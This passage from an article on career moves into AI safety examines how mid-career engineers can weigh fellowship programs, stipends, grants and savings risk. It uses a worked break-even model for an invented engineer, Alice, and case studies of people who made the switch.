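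A commenter who has worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that the organisation runs its program mostly for the best three people in a cohort, and that this design would leave them out of the comparison. Thomas-Walters responded to a similar point from another commenter by arguing that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed on their own. Evidence about borderline applicants is also more useful to an engineer who doubts their fit. After her audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

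### The people missing from the figures

Almost none of these figures separate mid-career employees from students. Apart describes an IT professional with no AI experience who became a research lead, and LASR mentions engineers with ten years at Google, but neither says how many such people took part or what share of them changed jobs. The distinction matters because an engineer has to leave a well-paid job to switch, whereas a final-year student will soon be looking for work anyway. Engineers may have higher placement rates because of their skills, or lower ones because they refuse jobs that pay too little, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell which.

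People who learned that the work was not for them are even harder to find. TARA reports that 15 of its 19 finishers were more motivated to work in AI safety afterwards and one was less motivated, mainly because the material was difficult. Those results exclude the two people who dropped out, who may have learned the most about their fit. In Arb's survey, one of the 24 respondents had left AI safety, for "various reasons". Arb suggests further research into why some participants never moved into the field.

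An engineer who learns from a program that they dislike research, and stays in a job they like, has tested their fit successfully and avoided a bad career move, but they count as a failure in every placement rate. A very high rate may even mean that a program is a poor test, because nearly everyone it admits has already decided to move into AI safety. Before applying, an engineer can ask the organisers how many people in the last cohort had full-time jobs when they joined, and how many of those decided to stay in them.

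## What leaving costs, and what waiting costs

A part-time project takes up evenings and weekends, while leaving a job costs money. The full-time programs pay stipends that cover most living costs, so the larger financial risk is the job search afterward.

### A household on £4,500 a month

A hypothetical household lives on one engineer's salary and spends £4,500 a month, including the mortgage and childcare. The table shows what happens to its savings if the engineer resigns.

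| Period without the old salary | Stipend | Spending | Change in savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR, 13 weeks | £15,000 | £13,500 | +£1,500 |
| ERA, 10 weeks | £10,000 | about £10,400 | −£400 |
| Pivotal, 9 weeks | £6,000 to £8,000 | about £9,350 | −£1,350 to −£3,350 |
| Six-month job search | none | £27,000 | −£27,000 |

Pivotal's shortfall doesn't account for its housing support, but most of that support would go on London rent. The six-month job search costs eight times as much as the largest shortfall. With £15,000 in savings, the household could get through LASR comfortably and then run out of money less than four months into the search. If a partner brings home £2,000 a month, the search costs £15,000 instead.

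These figures show how long the household's savings would last, which depends on its spending. If the household normally saves some of its income, it loses more than the fall in its savings. An engineer on £90,000 in England takes home roughly £5,230 a month, so three months at LASR and six months of searching would mean about £47,000 in lost pay. After the stipend, the household is £32,000 worse off, although its savings fall by only £25,500. Losing a 6% employer pension contribution adds £4,000 to the loss.

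Tax could change the result for LASR. The British tax year ends on 5 April, so an engineer who resigns in January has already earned nine months of salary in that tax year. If the stipend is taxable, the 40% rate would reduce it from £15,000 to about £9,000 and leave the household £4,500 short. It is worth asking any program how it treats stipends for tax.

Other costs depend on where the family lives:

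- **Childcare.** In England, the funded hours for working parents generally require both parents to earn above a minimum. A stipend may not count, so resigning can raise the childcare bill.
- **Health insurance.** An American who resigns can usually keep the employer's plan for a time, but has to pay the full premium, which for a family is often more than $2,000 a month.
- **Relocation.** A room in London at £1,000 a month would cost £3,000 over LASR's 13 weeks, twice what the stipend leaves over, and the mortgage at home continues.
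- **The mortgage itself.** A new lender will want proof of income, so it's better to arrange any remortgage before resigning.

### Leave, shorter hours and grants

Unpaid leave removes most of the risk, because the engineer has a job to return to and can look for another one while earning. For the engineer on £90,000, a 13-week absence for LASR would cost about £700 after the stipend, not counting tax on the stipend or lost pension contributions. British employees have no general right to a sabbatical, so the employer must agree to the leave. A written agreement should state the return date, role and pay.

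Working fewer hours at a job can make a part-time program much easier. Going down to four days a week would cut the same engineer's take-home pay by about £870 a month. Over three months, the engineer would give up £2,600 for 13 free days, or about £25 an hour. The household would be £140 a month short, but the engineer could do research in the daytime. Employees in Britain can request a change of hours from their first day, though employers can refuse for business reasons.

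Grants can pay for either approach. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, offers *Career development and transition funding* to applicants from any country and at any career stage. It aims to decide within six weeks. Its examples include a senior machine learning engineer who wants six months of independent study, and it has paid for four months of part-time study and internships. One past recipient left a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute. The funder may turn down people who can get equivalent money elsewhere, and it may adjust a grant if the recipient gets other income, so an engineer may not receive a full grant on top of a program stipend. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* still lists the program as open, alongside a separate call that closes on 18 December 2026.

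BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000 for a full-time move and makes a decision in about two weeks. It has awarded 84 of these grants, worth $5.3 million in total, or $63,000 on average. At $1.30 to the pound, the average grant would support the invented household for nearly eleven months before tax.

BlueDot Impact's smaller Rapid Grants may be more useful for someone who wants to stay employed. They go up to $20,000, and BlueDot has made 1,359 of them, averaging about $3,200. The average grant is almost exactly what one day off a week for three months would cost the engineer above. Applicants can ask for funding for time to explore something new, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. People who have taken its courses are more likely to get a grant.

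Older career guides often recommend the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects. An engineer planning to rely on the new fund would first need to check whether it pays for individual career changes.

It makes sense to apply for a grant before resigning. A grant slows the rate at which savings run down, and a refusal is some evidence against leaving, although funders also refuse good applicants.

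### When the gamble pays

A published model of the decision follows Alice, an invented senior software engineer in her mid-thirties with enough savings for six months without pay. She leaves her job, applies for AI safety roles, and stops searching when she gets an offer or her runway ends. Leaving is worthwhile only if her expected gain per year of searching exceeds her burn rate:

λpG / ρ > c

Here λ is the number of applications she can make in a year, and p is the chance that any one of them leads to an offer. G is how much better the new job would be than the old one, in dollars per year, and c is her yearly burn rate. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less she values gains that come later. Dividing G by ρ turns a yearly gain into a lump sum. The break-even chance per application is therefore

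p* = cρ / (λG)

The length of Alice's runway affects how much she should expect to gain or lose, but not whether she should expect a gain or a loss. This is because she pays c for as long as she searches and has the same chance of an offer each month.

Suppose Alice keeps $180,000 a year and gives another $18,000 to charity. The new job pays $120,000, leaves nothing for donations, and does good that she values at $100,000 a year. G is then $22,000. With a discount rate of one third, an offer is worth $66,000. If she can make 24 applications a year and spends $50,000 a year while applying, she breaks even when each application has a 3.2% chance of an offer. At that rate, 12 applications over six months give her about a 32% chance of an offer, so searching can be reasonable even if it would fail about two times in three.

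But small changes in Alice's estimates can move the threshold a lot, because G is a small difference between large numbers. If she values the work at $90,000 instead of $100,000, the break-even chance rises to 5.8%. At $80,000 it is 35%, and below $78,000 leaving is never worthwhile. Few people can estimate the value of a job they have never done to within 10%. The model also leaves out job satisfaction, which can matter a lot. The former developer who wrote *An AI safety career switch postmortem* had felt merely "adequate" at programming, and found it "extremely nice to feel good at something again" while studying AI policy.

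The model's assumption that Alice gets her old job back if the search fails is too optimistic. If finding another job took three more months, a failed search would cost an extra $12,500. The model also counts each lost dollar as equally bad, but for a family with a mortgage, losing the last £5,000 of savings matters far more than losing the first.

**Donations.** If Alice's six-month search fails, charities lose $9,000 and she loses $25,000 that she could have given them. Donating that money would almost certainly have done some good. This is a strong argument, but only for people who really would donate the money. A commenter told Jim, a 57-year-old consultant whose search comes up below, that he would do more good by keeping his career and donating. Jim agreed that this was possible, but wanted to be personally involved.

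Alice does $100,000 of good a year in her job, but she adds only the difference between that and what the person hired in her place would have done. If the runner-up would have done 90% as much good, Alice adds $10,000 a year, far less than the $78,000 that she and her charities give up.

The expected gap between Alice and the runner-up depends on how talent is distributed among applicants, which nobody has measured in AI safety. If a few applicants are many times better than the rest, the gap grows with the number of applicants, because being hired from a large pool suggests that Alice may be one of those few. If no applicant is vastly better than the rest, the gap stays about the same however many people apply.

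The evidence on who would fill a post if Alice didn't is mixed. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with career changers and people involved in hiring, describes a hiring manager who routinely finds at least 20 candidates in a round who look ready to advance. That suggests the runners-up are strong. But some organisations would rather leave a post empty for months than risk a bad hire, so a post there may stay empty if Alice doesn't take it.

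The model's further conclusion that far too many people apply is less convincing, because it compares Alice's $690 cost for one more application with $18,000 in donations lost over a full year. When both losses are measured over a failed six-month search, Alice loses $25,000 and charities lose $9,000, so she already bears most of the cost.

The formula treats applications as independent, but whatever led one employer to reject Alice may lead the next to reject her too. Suppose she is equally likely to be a strong fit, with a 5% chance of success per application, or a weak fit, with a 1% chance. After 12 rejections, the chance that she is a strong fit falls from 50% to 38%, and her chance of success on the next application falls from 3% to 2.5%. Many rejections are therefore a reason to reconsider before spending more savings.

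### What a test is worth to Alice

We can use the same invented numbers to estimate how much a test could help. With 12 applications, someone who is a strong fit has a 46% chance of at least one offer, and someone who is a weak fit has an 11% chance. Alice doesn't know which she is, so her chance is 29%. That is slightly below the 32% she needs to break even, so she should stay in her job.

Suppose she first does a part-time project that correctly identifies her fit three times in four. A good result raises her chance of an offer to 37%, and a bad one lowers it to 20%. Her threshold for leaving is 32%, so she would leave after a good result and stay after a bad one. With a threshold of 15% she would leave after either result, and with a threshold of 45% she would stay after either, so in those cases the project would not help her make this decision.

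The model can also be used to estimate the test's value in dollars. Leaving gains about $10,200 on average for a strong fit and loses about $14,900 for a weak fit. After a good result, Alice has a 75% chance of being a strong fit, so leaving is worth about $3,900 on average. Half of all results are good, so the test is worth about $2,000 to her before she does it. That is about $15 an hour for 130 hours of evening work, which is poor pay for a senior engineer. The test is worth more if she enjoys the project or gets a reference that improves her later applications.

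A test worth $2,000 doesn't justify spending $25,000 of savings to learn the same thing. This supports the premise that leaving costs far more than a project does, but it also favours short tests over long ones. If Alice would learn nearly as much from a weekend and two job applications, they are the better choice.

### Two searches

Jim, an urban planning consultant, was 57 and could have retired within a year when he decided to move into AI safety. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), he describes spending about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and some contract work by the end of 2024. He applied for 24 jobs in 2024 and 27 in the first four months of 2025. After 50 rejections, he became operations director at MATS in June 2025.

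Jim's one offer from about 51 applications is a success rate of 2%, below Alice's break-even point. If he had been spending savings at her rate, stopping would probably have been wise. But he was working part-time, had his family's support and faced no deadline, so he could continue. In 2024 he also applied for jobs at Alice's assumed pace of 24 a year while keeping paid work. For someone who can do the same, resigning would give them more time to prepare but wouldn't increase the number of applications they make.

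Jim thinks he already had the skills MATS hired him for. During the search he learned how the field worked and met people who could vouch for him. Three of the references he gave MATS came from contract work and an incubator program he did during that time.

A software engineer who had just finished their studies left their job in 2023 and had work in AI policy three months later. They had seen the role advertised but ignored it because it was an internship that asked for event-planning experience. A friend who ran an AI safety organisation, where the engineer had volunteered, later suggested them for the role because he knew they were free, so leaving the job probably helped. But the role was organising an international event with little supervision, and the engineer called it the hardest job of their life. By 2025 they were looking for a new project.

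Both people succeeded, and both had financial flexibility. *New talent is coming to AI safety* includes interviews with people who were still looking. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. Eight months without pay would cost the invented household £36,000. Most interviewees came forward after an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Still, a household that budgets for three months because one engineer needed three could easily run out of money.

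### The case against waiting

If AI progress is fast enough, even a few months may matter. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, said in an interview recorded in May (Qureshi, 2026) that forecasters with good track records gave a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research in 2026. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance of this by the end of 2028. Todd thinks automation could compress about five years of AI progress into one, which would leave less time to influence what happens.

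Suppose an engineer's work stops mattering at the end of 2028. A three-month delay starting in January 2027 would waste 12.5% of the 24 months left. If the work matters for ten more years, the same delay wastes only 2.5%. Alice's discount rate falls between these cases, cutting the value of a move by about 8% for each three months of delay. Her test would then be worth about $1,800 instead of $2,000, so this much urgency doesn't change the result. Someone certain of the 2028 deadline would lose more from the delay, but would also have less time to earn back the cost of a failed search.

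Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the shortest timeline, because people at different career stages have different amounts of influence. An engineer who could do useful safety work tomorrow loses more by waiting than someone who still has to learn the basics. Growing competition for places is another reason to hurry.

Todd also says people can get into operations, communications and policy roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He recommends a three-month transition guide by Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, who thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can make the move in that time. The engineer who found policy work shows it can happen. But even a driven applicant can't do it if the hiring process takes eight months, and Jim needed well over a year. If Beard is right, that is also a reason to keep the job, because a three-month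 search is short enough to do while employed.

An engineer can start a project this week while still employed, apply for jobs in the same month, and continue the project while employers decide. Someone with three months' notice couldn't start a new job immediately anyway. Working ten hours a week instead of 40 means about 390 fewer hours of safety work over three months, but only if the engineer would otherwise have been doing useful safety work full-time. Most people who resign without an offer spend much of that time on applications.

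Someone who already has an offer loses more by waiting. An engineer who turns down LASR's January cohort has to wait until June for the next one, and may not get in again. They have also just passed LASR's selection, so another evening project would probably teach them little more about their fit. They would do better to spend the weeks before the start date negotiating leave.
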